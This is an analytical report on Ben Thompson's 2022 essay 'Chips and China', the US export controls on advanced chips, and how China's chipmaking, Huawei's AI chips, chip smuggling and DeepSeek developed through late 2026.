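# Ben Thompson's "Chips and China" and the October 2022 export controls

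## The October 2022 rules and what the essay says about them

*Chips and China* is an essay about the export controls that the United States placed on China's chip industry in October 2022. Export controls forbid firms to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. These ones covered the most advanced chips and the tools for making them. Ben Thompson, an American technology analyst, published the essay on his site Stratechery on 25 October, eighteen days after the first of the rules took effect. He argued that China would take a long time to develop advanced chips of its own, that its AI would suffer in the meantime, and that the controls had made Taiwan less safe. On his *About* page, Thompson says that he has worked at Microsoft and Automattic and lived in Taiwan for many years, and that his subscribers include technology executives and investors. Most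 of his writing is for subscribers only, but this essay was one of his free weekly articles.

A fab is a factory that makes chips. Some companies, most notably Intel, have traditionally designed and made their own chips, while a foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in China, makes chips that other companies design. The industry labels each generation of its manufacturing process, or node, in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means denser and usually faster chips. Chipmakers use the newest nodes, called the leading edge, to make AI and phone processors. The essay treats nodes of 28 nm and above as old, or trailing edge, and chips made on them go into cars, appliances and many other products.

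Fabs use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers, a step called lithography. The older method uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm. The newer one uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nm, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines. A fab without EUV can still draw very fine lines by exposing the same layer several times (multi-patterning), but this costs more and causes more defects, which lowers the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

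### What the rules restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, brought in the rules on 7, 12 and 21 October. It invited comments only afterwards, citing the urgency of countering China.

Under the BIS rules, a finished chip needs a licence for China only if it reaches two limits. The first is an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting volatile memory. The second is a processing power score of 4,800, which BIS calculates by multiplying the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip reaches this score if it performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers (600 × 8) or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers (300 × 16). If a chip scores differently in different number formats, its highest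 score counts, and BIS uses the highest speed that the manufacturer advertises. Computers containing chips that reach both limits also need a licence.

BIS also added a control based on whether items will be used in a supercomputer, which it defines as a system that can reach 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.) Even a chip below the limits above can need a licence if the exporter knows it will go into such a machine in China.

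For fabs, the test is what the factory makes. An exporter needs a licence for any item under American jurisdiction, however humble, if it knows that the item will help to develop or produce chips at a Chinese fab that makes one of these:

- logic chips, the kind that calculate, at 16/14 nm or below, or with transistors that are not flat;
- NAND memory, the kind that keeps data when the power is off, with 128 layers or more;
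- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nm half-pitch or less.

An exporter who does not know what the fab makes also needs a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology. BIS restricted exports of certain chipmaking machines regardless of which fab they were bound for. It also required licences for items that would help Chinese firms build their own chipmaking machines, which bears directly on Thompson's question of whether China can rebuild the supply chain at home.

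The rules also extended well beyond American goods. "US persons", roughly American citizens, residents and companies, now needed a licence to ship or service equipment for an advanced Chinese fab, or to help others ship it, even if the equipment was outside American jurisdiction. For example, an American engineer needed a licence to maintain a foreign machine in such a fab.

The other provision covers foreign-made goods. Under a foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over an item made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose major equipment is a direct product of such technology or software. Nearly every advanced fab depends on American equipment, so the rule applies to a foundry in Taiwan that makes a controlled AI chip for a Chinese customer. BIS wrote new rules of this type for advanced chips and for supercomputers.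 It also widened an existing one to cover more foreign goods bound for 28 Chinese organisations already on its Entity List, a register of parties that it considers a security risk. The 28 include several national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii.

The rules formally require licenses rather than ban exports. BIS reviews most applications with a "presumption of denial", but it considers chipmaking equipment case by case when the fab in China belongs to a company from the United States or certain friendly countries. It also let foreign firms keep assembling and testing controlled chips in China until April 2023, if the chips were for customers outside China.

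### The break with earlier policy

President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the thinking behind the rules in a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before they were issued. He named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as the technologies that would matter most in the coming decade. Until then, the United States had used a "sliding scale" on which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. Sullivan said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He also said that year's controls on Russia had shown that export controls, if applied thoroughly enough, could wear down an adversary's military over time as well as deny it technology.

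*New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (Schneider and Zhang, 2022) shows most clearly how large a change this was. Wolf, a former BIS official whose law practice represented many of the affected firms, said in this interview that Cold War controls had a broad strategic purpose, but that from the 1990s officials worked from lists of specific items with an identifiable link to weapons. A part might be on the list because it withstood radiation or ran at a frequency that military radar uses. The chips and tools in the new rules have no such feature, and Wolf had no doubt that the overwhelming majority of their uses are commercial. BIS controls them because modern weapons need advanced computing, which needs advanced chips, which in turn need certain machines and the people who service them. Wolf found nothing in the text of the rules to indicate a purely economic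 motive, and he thought BIS had tried to leave the supply of older chips alone.

BIS itself justifies the rules on military and political grounds, citing nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, electronic warfare and the surveillance of Chinese citizens, with AI as a means to several of these. Gregory Allen, who directed an AI governance project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made the case for the rules that month in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*. He started from China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to make the best commercial technology available to the armed forces. Allen argued that a control that depends on the line between civilian and military buyers cannot work if a government erases that line. As evidence, he cited the Obama administration's 2015 move to stop Intel from selling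 high-end processors to China's National University of Defense Technology. Direct sales ended, but shell companies bought the chips instead, and the university kept building leading supercomputers with them.

In early September, letters from the Commerce Department had already stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. Critics thought this was self-defeating. Chinese chip designers had been losing to Nvidia, which by one estimate had 95 percent of the country's AI chip sales, and without Nvidia they would get the customers and revenue they needed to catch up. Allen accepted this reasoning but replied that the October rules stopped them from catching up this way. The rules imposed four connected "chokeholds", on AI chips, on the software for designing them, on the machines for manufacturing them, and on the components of those machines, so a Chinese designer could win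 all of Nvidia's orders and still have nowhere to get a competitive chip made.

Thompson acknowledged how aggressive the rules were. The old policy had aimed to keep the United States two nodes ahead, while the new one, as he read it, tried to push China below the level it had already reached, for instance by shutting down SMIC's 14 nm production line. Because Washington meant to keep the chip limits fixed as technology advanced, the gap would widen without further restrictions.

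For all his support, Allen saw holes. Chinese companies could buy chips for data centres in other countries and smuggle some of them home. BIS lacked the staff and money to police the rules. Allied governments had not yet joined in, and China might seek leverage in older chips instead. (His shorthand for the power limit, 300 trillion operations a second, is only the 16-bit case of the formula that BIS wrote.)

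### What Thompson argues

The essay covers very little of this. Thompson links to two of his earlier subscriber updates on the rules and describes the rules' scope in about a sentence, saying that they limit high-end fabs and the equipment and people that go into them, but not the trailing edge. He does not discuss the thresholds, Sullivan's speech or the reach over foreign-made goods. He takes Washington's change of course as given and considers the consequences.

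Judging by his own summaries, Thompson was less hostile to the controls in the updates than the essay alone might suggest. In *Chips*, Stratechery's index of his pieces on the subject, he describes the American position as one that "makes logical sense, even as it makes the status quo more fragile". The later update, which he dates to 17 October in *YMTC*, covered the AI motive for the rules and how differently China might interpret them. A day later he returned to this mismatch on his podcast, Sharp Tech, in *Questions, Concerns and Unknowns after the China Chip Ban* (2022), which focused on how Beijing would probably see a narrow American purpose as a broad attack. The episode's notes list Allen's paper, so Thompson very likely knew the case for the rules when he wrote the essay.

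The first 3,500 words of Thompson's essay, by his count, describe how Intel lost its manufacturing lead to TSMC and ASML. He includes this history because he thinks China must now follow the same path with far less help. TSMC advanced with specialist partners, while China has to reproduce TSMC, ASML and the firms that supply ASML with mirrors and lasers. Thompson lists China's advantages as the knowledge that it can be done, the technology China already has, and "unlimited money and infinite motivation".

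He then turns to trailing-edge chips, where China was already gaining share. In his account, the rules don't restrict these chips because American consumers depend on them and American toolmakers earn about a third of their revenue in China. But he sees a new weakness for the United States, which makes few such chips. He also raises the risk to Taiwan. The idea that the world's dependence on Taiwan's fabs deters a Chinese attack is often called the silicon shield, and Thompson worries that a China cut off from TSMC's best chips has less reason to keep TSMC safe.

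At the end of "Chips and China", Thompson asks whether the ban was the right move, and his answer depends on the time horizon. In the medium term, he expects significant damage to Chinese AI, which needs large numbers of very good processors. In the long run, the United States may have given up what would otherwise have been a permanent economic advantage, since without politics nobody would take on the cost of competing with TSMC or ASML when they could buy from them. In the short run, the danger to Taiwan has increased, though Thompson is sceptical, on balance, that a conflict will come, because war would ruin both economies.

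Thompson and Allen disagree mainly about the long run, and specifically about what China would have done without the controls. As CSIS's Allen read it, the Biden administration believed that the American lead was too small to last on its own. Thompson thinks that distance and cost would have protected it indefinitely. His view depends heavily on the qualification "absent politics", however, because he concedes in the same essay that China was already trying to build its own chip industry and that the effort had only become more urgent. If Beijing was going to pay for a domestic industry regardless, the United States gave up less by imposing the controls than he feared.

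Later events can test much of this. The manufacturing claims can be checked against which nodes Chinese fabs reach, at what yields, and how much they still rely on foreign machines. SMIC had already made 7 nm chips on ASML's DUV equipment when Thompson wrote, so another such chip would not refute him, but a Chinese EUV machine in production would be a serious surprise. The AI claims can be checked against how far Chinese models trail American ones and whether a chip shortage explains the gap. The fear of a lost advantage can be checked against American chip firms' sales and the rise of Chinese rivals, first in China and then abroad.

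Thompson's predictions are harder to check because he never says how many years the medium term lasts or when the long run begins. China's share of trailing-edge production can at least be tracked. His claim about Taiwan is the hardest to judge, since he said both that the risk of war had risen and that war remained unlikely, and years of peace would be consistent with either.

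## Could China build its own advanced chips?

In his Stratechery essay, Thompson argues that China would need a long time to build advanced chips, mostly by recounting how today's leading chipmakers got ahead. A fab costs an enormous amount to build, while each extra chip costs very little, so its owner needs a way to spread the cost. TSMC and Intel did this differently, and Thompson traces Intel's decline to that difference.

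### How TSMC and ASML overtook Intel

TSMC spreads the cost of a fab over decades. It built its Fab 2 in 1990 and was still running it in 2022, along with six others more than twenty years old. It had already written off the cost of these fabs, so nearly all their revenue was profit. They stayed busy because TSMC made chips for other companies. When Morris Chang planned the business in 1987, he judged that manufacturing was the only strength Taiwan might have, and he knew American chip designers who wanted to start companies but couldn't afford a fab. Thousands of firms now design chips without owning a fab. Most don't need the newest node and keep ordering the same chip for as long as they sell the product it goes into.

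Intel had no such customers. It made its own processors, and each generation was so much faster than the last that old production lines weren't worth keeping. It paid for new fabs by charging a premium for its newest chips. As equipment became more expensive, its managers tried to use the same machines for longer, which later hurt the company.

ASML got its chance in the early 2000s, when the industry moved to 300 mm wafers. Nikon, Intel's lithography supplier, enlarged its existing design, which had to move the heavier wafers more slowly. Intel's margins were high enough to absorb the slowdown, but TSMC's and Samsung's weren't. ASML designed a new machine that measured one wafer while exposing another, and TSMC built fabs around it and worked through the faults with ASML. TSMC put some of the extra profit into research and pushed ASML towards immersion lithography, which prints finer lines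 by filling the gap between lens and wafer with liquid. Nikon's immersion machines were never as good, and even Intel began buying from ASML.

By 2012 immersion lithography was nearing its limits, and ASML had spent eleven years on EUV without being sure it would ever ship. Every second, an EUV machine fires a laser twice at each of 50,000 droplets of molten tin, and a series of extremely smooth mirrors directs the resulting light. Three chipmakers helped fund the rest of the work. Intel bought 15 percent of ASML for $3.1 billion, TSMC 5 percent for $1.03 billion and Samsung 3 percent for $630 million. Intel also contributed $1 billion for research, and the other two contributed $345 million each.

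Intel, the largest backer, still thought it could reach 10 nm and then 7 nm with the immersion machines it already owned, by patterning layers four times. TSMC had better reasons to switch to EUV. It made many different chips in smaller lots, so it had less chance to perfect a difficult process on any one of them. It had also gone through two big changes of technology with ASML, and its customer Apple would pay for the fastest chips in large volumes. TSMC used EUV for the critical layers of its 5 nm chips in 2020. Intel failed for years to ship its 10 nm chips, which roughly matched TSMC's 7 nm, and had to rework its next process around EUV.

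### What China would have to repeat

Thompson thinks China must rebuild a supply chain that includes TSMC, ASML, toolmakers such as Lam Research, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, and ASML's German suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf. China had little reason to make these companies' products itself while it could buy them abroad. Now it would have to work as Intel did, "doing too much on its own".

Thompson's comparison with Intel suggests that advanced Chinese chips would be expensive and scarce, not that China can't make them. Intel could make its troubled chips, but too few of them worked for it to earn a profit. Thompson says that China can pay for poor yields, especially on military chips.

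Thompson considers customers a more meaningful advantage for China than money. TSMC needed Apple, AMD and Nvidia to pay for performance and to work with it through each new generation, and he expected Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to join Huawei in doing the same for Chinese chipmakers.

### The Mate 60 Pro

On 29 August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a processor designed by its subsidiary HiSilicon. TechInsights, a firm that takes electronics apart to study how they were made, measured the chip at 107 square millimetres, 2 percent larger than its predecessor, which TSMC had made at 5 nm. The spacing of its transistors and lowest wires was finer than SMIC's 14 nm process allows but coarser than a 5 nm process allows. TechInsights concluded that SMIC had made the chip on N+2, its second 7 nm process, without EUV.

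The chip alarmed Washington, but specialists were less surprised. In *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, James noted that TSMC and Intel had both made 7 nm products with DUV alone. He thought multi-patterning could take SMIC to 5 nm and potentially 3 nm, but with lower yields and higher costs, which a state set on self-sufficiency might ignore.

Thompson replied that October in Stratechery's *China Chips and Moore's Law*. He wrote that SMIC had made a simpler 7 nm chip in 2022, so a better one was normal progress, and that the newer chip was almost certainly uneconomic. He criticized the rules for drawing the line at 10 nm, because the machines that make 10 nm chips can also make 7 nm ones. He argued that the line that matters is 5 nm, because below 7 nm a chipmaker needs EUV to keep making computing cheaper.

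Thompson was wrong about the rules, which set the limit for logic chips at 16/14 nm. He had himself written in 2022 that Washington wanted to shut SMIC's 14 nm line. His mistake makes the controls look more effective than they were, because SMIC was making 7 nm chips for a flagship phone within a year of a rule meant to stop 14 nm production.

His point about the machines also holds at 14 nm, and it exposes a gap in the equipment controls. The rules depend largely on what a fab makes, but the same tool can be used for several nodes. ChinaTalk's *Huawei's Breakthrough* (2023) judged that Chinese firms were probably making advanced chips with foreign tools sold to them for work at 28 nm and above. It added that Washington could still ban servicing, which could disable machines already in China.

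### What a low yield costs

Thompson supports his 5 nm line by calculating the cost per transistor. He divides the price of a TSMC wafer by the number of transistors on it, which is the transistor density times the wafer's area. A 300 mm wafer covers about 70,700 square millimetres. At 7 nm it holds about 6,450 billion transistors and costs $9,346, or $1.45 per billion.

| TSMC process | Wafer price | Transistors per mm² | Price per billion transistors |
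|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm (2019) | $9,346 | 91.2 million | $1.45 |
| 5 nm (2020) | $16,988 | 138.2 million | $1.74 |
| 3 nm, later version (2023) | $20,000 | 215.6 million | $1.31 |

EUV at first made transistors more expensive. At 5 nm, the wafer price rose 82 percent while density rose only 52 percent. At 3 nm, density rose another 56 percent and the price rose 18 percent, so transistors became cheaper than they had ever been without EUV. If this continues, a country without EUV will fall further behind each year, which is why Thompson wanted people to judge the controls by "the capabilities of 2030 and beyond".

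The table's figures are correct only if the whole wafer becomes working chips. The fab pays for the whole wafer even when some chips fail, so the true cost is the table's figure divided by the yield, the share of chips that work. At 7 nm, that is $2.90 per billion transistors if half the chips work and $5.80 if a quarter do.

A rich buyer can afford low yields. About 660 chips the size of the Mate 60 Pro's fit on a wafer, ignoring waste at the edge. At TSMC's 7 nm price, each working chip would cost $14 if they all worked and $71 if only a fifth did. The maker of an expensive phone can absorb the difference, and so can an army with no other supplier. Huawei shipped more than 100 million products with its Kirin chips between 2023 and October 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026).

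But half the yield also means half as many chips from the same machines, and China can't freely buy more of the best machines. For AI, which needs many large chips, that limit is more serious than the cost.

### SMIC in late 2026

SMIC's best known process is N+3, which it uses for Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) compares N+3 with a chip made on TSMC's N6, a refined 7 nm process that uses EUV. N+3 is slightly denser, with 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre against 107.7 million.

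SMIC reached this density using a method that Intel had struggled with. According to the team's reconstruction, SMIC prints lines 128 nm apart, forms thin walls along their sides, and removes the original lines. It then repeats the process on the walls, which leaves lines 32 nm apart. The chips' efficiency hasn't caught up with their density. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20 percent more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5, though part of that gap comes from Huawei's designs.

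So SMIC hasn't crossed Thompson's line. TSMC's first 5 nm process had 138.2 million transistors per square millimetre, and TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* also places N+3 well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. Yet STEEL Team and colleagues estimate that one more DUV generation, though harder and more expensive, could reach 137.8 million, about the density TSMC introduced in 2020. Thompson's line was about cost, and it still looks sound.

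Huawei is also stacking circuits in layers, a method it calls LogicFolding. It launched its first such processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in September 2026, according to *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (Li and Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Huawei aims for 295 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031, but that figure includes the transistors in every layer. Counting the same way, STEEL Team and colleagues get about 460 million for an AMD chip in 2026.

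Reliable yield figures are scarce. A 2025 Korean report, reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki as *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, gave an expected yield of about 30 percent for SMIC's "5 nm" process and prices 50 percent above TSMC's. If both figures were right, a working transistor from SMIC would cost five times as much as one from TSMC, assuming a perfect yield at TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* gives a yield of about 20 percent for large AI chips from the Chinese designer Cambricon.

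SMIC can evidently afford this. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 90.8 percent of it from China, and its profit more than doubled from a year earlier, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). Its co-chief executive named power and controller chips among the faster-growing products. Those chips mostly don't need the newest nodes, so the company-wide results are weak evidence of whether N+3 makes money.

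SMIC is no longer the only fab to watch. STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group on the government's orders. Huawei is building its own fabs, and export controls don't cover all of them, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Restrictions on named companies become less effective as the know-how spreads.

### Huawei's AI chips and their memory

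SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026. It estimated that if all that capacity went to Huawei's Ascend AI chips, Huawei could have tens of millions of dies (individual pieces of silicon) a year. Huawei's plans are far smaller. A report on SemiWiki put Huawei's production goal for the Ascend 950DT, due in late 2026, at about 100,000.

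Yield is one likely reason Huawei can make chips for millions of phones while Chinese AI chips remain scarce. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the 910C, had two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres. Many of these dies reportedly came from TSMC, so the chip's sales overstated what SMIC could make. The 950 series depends much more on SMIC and uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI, a research group, thinks Huawei shrank the dies to raise the yield. A large die is more likely to contain a defect, and yield falls exponentially with area. In the simplest model, if 20 percent of dies work at 665 mm², the same process would yield 38 percent at 400 mm² and 77 percent at the size of the Mate 60 Pro's chip.

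Memory is the other constraint. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked DRAM placed close to the processor. Huawei's 950DT has 144 gigabytes of it. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that in late November 2026 no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping it without naming the source. So it is hard to say how far Huawei could raise output if foreign memory or old stock ran out. China is much further along in ordinary DRAM. The Chinese company CXMT supplied memory for some Kirin 9030 phones, although others contained current Samsung chips.

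Huawei has brought the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027, according to Ma (2026) in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*. The launch date doesn't show how many of the chips Huawei can make.

### Lithography and other tools

The essay contains one clear error about China's starting point. Thompson wrote that the Shanghai firm SMEE "has built its own immersion lithography machines". Less than a year later, in a passage that ChinaTalk quotes, he wrote that SMEE was building machines with krypton fluoride lasers, a technology from around the turn of the century, and still had to master argon fluoride lasers, then immersion, then EUV. He rarely put a number on how long independence would take, but in that passage he suggested it might be 15 years.

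China began producing immersion machines only in 2026. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) cites a Reuters source who named the maker as Aishengna, a state-owned company that has absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. Aishengna planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. The machines still need testing and remain far behind ASML's. China kept buying the DUV machines it was allowed to buy, and accounted for about 16 percent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026.

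It is also unclear how much of the new technology is Chinese. According to a Financial Times report relayed in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), the flagship domestic DUV machine uses a type of lens that Zeiss sells only to ASML. This illustrates Thompson's point that copying ASML means copying its suppliers too. A handful of machines is also consistent with the AI Futures Project's June 2026 forecast that China would produce immersion tools on a commercial scale only in the mid-2030s, as recounted in ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026).

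Still, Thompson worried in 2023 that the Mate 60 Pro might distract Beijing from the slow work on tools, but it didn't. The state set up Aishengna, with seven billion yuan, the same month the phone came out. Li (2026) reports in *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* that Huawei now backs lithography suppliers and connects them with SMIC and other chipmakers. Progress looks faster outside lithography. American Affairs projects that by 2028 every new Chinese fab will probably be able to use domestic machines for half its tools, though the other half may include the hardest ones to replace.

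EUV is further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype machine that was years away from production. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reported in October that Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, had confirmed that China was developing EUV. That month a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt light source, while ASML's production machines use hundreds of watts. The light source, which is only one part of an EUV machine, is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026).

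### The home customers

Thompson's prediction about customers has come true for the country as a whole. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that the two companies were on course to dominate China's AI server market by mid-2026. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expected domestic chips to take nearly all of the market. These totals don't show purchases by Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu separately, so they can't confirm his claim about those three companies.

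Apple also did more for TSMC than buy chips. Alibaba comes closer to Apple's role, because its subsidiary T-Head designs chips and could use the processes that SMIC is passing on. Huawei had already played that role before the United States cut it off in 2020, as the only customer for N7+, TSMC's first process with EUV.

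## Did the controls slow Chinese AI, and what did they cost American firms?

Thompson expected the controls to damage Chinese AI in the medium term, and thought the United States might lose a permanent economic advantage in the long run. The two effects are hard to separate, because the chips that American firms most want to sell to China are the ones Chinese companies want for AI. Washington has wavered between these concerns for four years.

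### The chip rules since 2022

The October 2022 rules only just covered Nvidia's A100. The chip performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 4,992 against a limit of 4,800, and its links to other chips ran at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the limit. The rules restricted a chip only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia slowed the links to 400 gigabytes a second, left the processor unchanged and sold the result in China as the A800. It later modified its newer H100 in the same way to make the H800.

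Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, so slower links between the chips leave each one idle for longer before data arrives from the others. Thompson wrote on Stratechery that this slowed AI development and made it more expensive but didn't halt it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security closed the loophole in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new rule dropped the test of link speed, so a score of 4,800 alone was enough to restrict a chip. It also limited processing power per square millimetre, so that buyers couldn't assemble the same power from smaller chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H100's processing power but more and faster memory. This makes it poor for training models but quite good for running them.

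In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in stock and orders. Washington granted some licences in August, but sales under them came to only about $60 million, according to the *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* section of Nvidia's annual report.

The US then loosened its policy. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25 percent of the proceeds went to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has the H100's processing power, more than six times the H20's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Under the revision, BIS reviews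 applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The new score threshold is more than four times the 2022 limit.

Under the rule, a firm can ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China as it ships to American customers, and the exports must not delay American orders. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent laboratory must also test the chips in the United States, and Washington collects its 25 percent through a tariff Nvidia pays on the chips that enter the country for testing.

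Nvidia reported that Beijing had restricted H200 purchases and that the company had shipped only a fraction of what its licences allowed. It also said it couldn't pass any of the tariff on to customers. Sales rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026 before Nvidia stopped shipping. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, gave no reason, according to the Reuters story in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

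The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers chips that never enter China. Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced Nvidia chip could rent time on one abroad. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how the Singapore-based firm Megaspeed used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies.

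Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined score of 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence because of the risk of diversion.

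### Restricted chips that reached China anyway

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He did not say how many chips were smuggled.

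The largest recent estimate, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026, *No Red Flags*). That is roughly 750,000 to a million chips, if each draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling.

Nanos and colleagues rely partly on private data, but they also show a gap in public trade statistics. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them. China reports importing 75 times more in servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China. Many of these are ordinary servers that no rule restricts, so Nanos and colleagues look at average prices. In some of the trade, the average is around $400,000 a unit, which is too high for anything but AI servers. They find at least $11 billion of AI servers in 2026 this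 way. The inference is reasonable, but an average price can't show exactly which chips the servers hold.

Estimates for earlier years were much lower. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little people outside the trade know about its size.

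Even so, the $11 billion leak is more than three times what Nvidia earned from its licensed data-centre chips in China between February and October 2026, which was at most $3.3 billion. But it is only about 4 percent of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue over those nine months.

### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering and performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public model of the time. DeepSeek built it on V3, which it had trained on 2,048 H800 chips in under two months. The company estimated that this training run cost about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 an hour. The figure leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the chips, but it still shocked investors, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day.

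Thompson responded in an essay called *DeepSeek FAQ*, pointing out that DeepSeek hadn't needed to break the rules, since the H800 had been legal when Nvidia sold it. In his view, many of V3's odder design choices made sense only as ways around the H800's slow links. For example, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication with other chips. He thought that with H100s they would probably have used a bigger cluster and skipped much of this work.

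Thompson drew two conclusions about the controls that are in tension. He argued that chips mattered more than ever, because America's lead in software was disappearing and the U.S. government can block chip shipments but can't stop ideas from spreading. He also concluded that the controls seemed to have caused the innovations that had caused such alarm, and that these would work on Huawei's chips too. He disliked the thinking behind the policy, which he saw as denying China past innovations instead of competing on future ones. Later that year he proposed ending the chip ban altogether.

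R1 is good evidence that the 2022 rule had a loophole. It is much weaker evidence about what a rule without the loophole would do, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rule. DeepSeek's statements also point to a real shortage of chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, it wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power.

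### The gap in models and the gap in computing power

By December 2026 the best Chinese models were close behind American ones. That month, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Epoch AI, using its own index, had put the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months. Because the two measures differ, the figures only suggest that the gap narrowed. Neither measure covers models that American companies keep for their own use.

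The gap in computing power is far wider. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the United States had about three quarters of the total performance of the AI computing clusters Epoch could identify, and China had 15 percent. Epoch's list covered only a fraction of the world's clusters, and Chinese owners had started to say less about theirs.

Another rough measure is Nvidia's revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters, which the company reports in *Segment Information*, a note to its annual accounts. Nvidia's financial years end in late January.

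| Financial year | Customers based in China | Customers based in the US | US sales as a multiple of Chinese sales | China's share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | $31.5 billion | 2.6 | 20% |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | $77.5 billion | 3.1 | 19% |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | $149.6 billion | 7.6 | 9% |

These figures include gaming cards and other products, and leave out Google's and Huawei's AI chips and most smuggled chips. But Huawei's output is still too small to close the gap, and adding $11 billion of diverted servers to a recent year wouldn't close it either.

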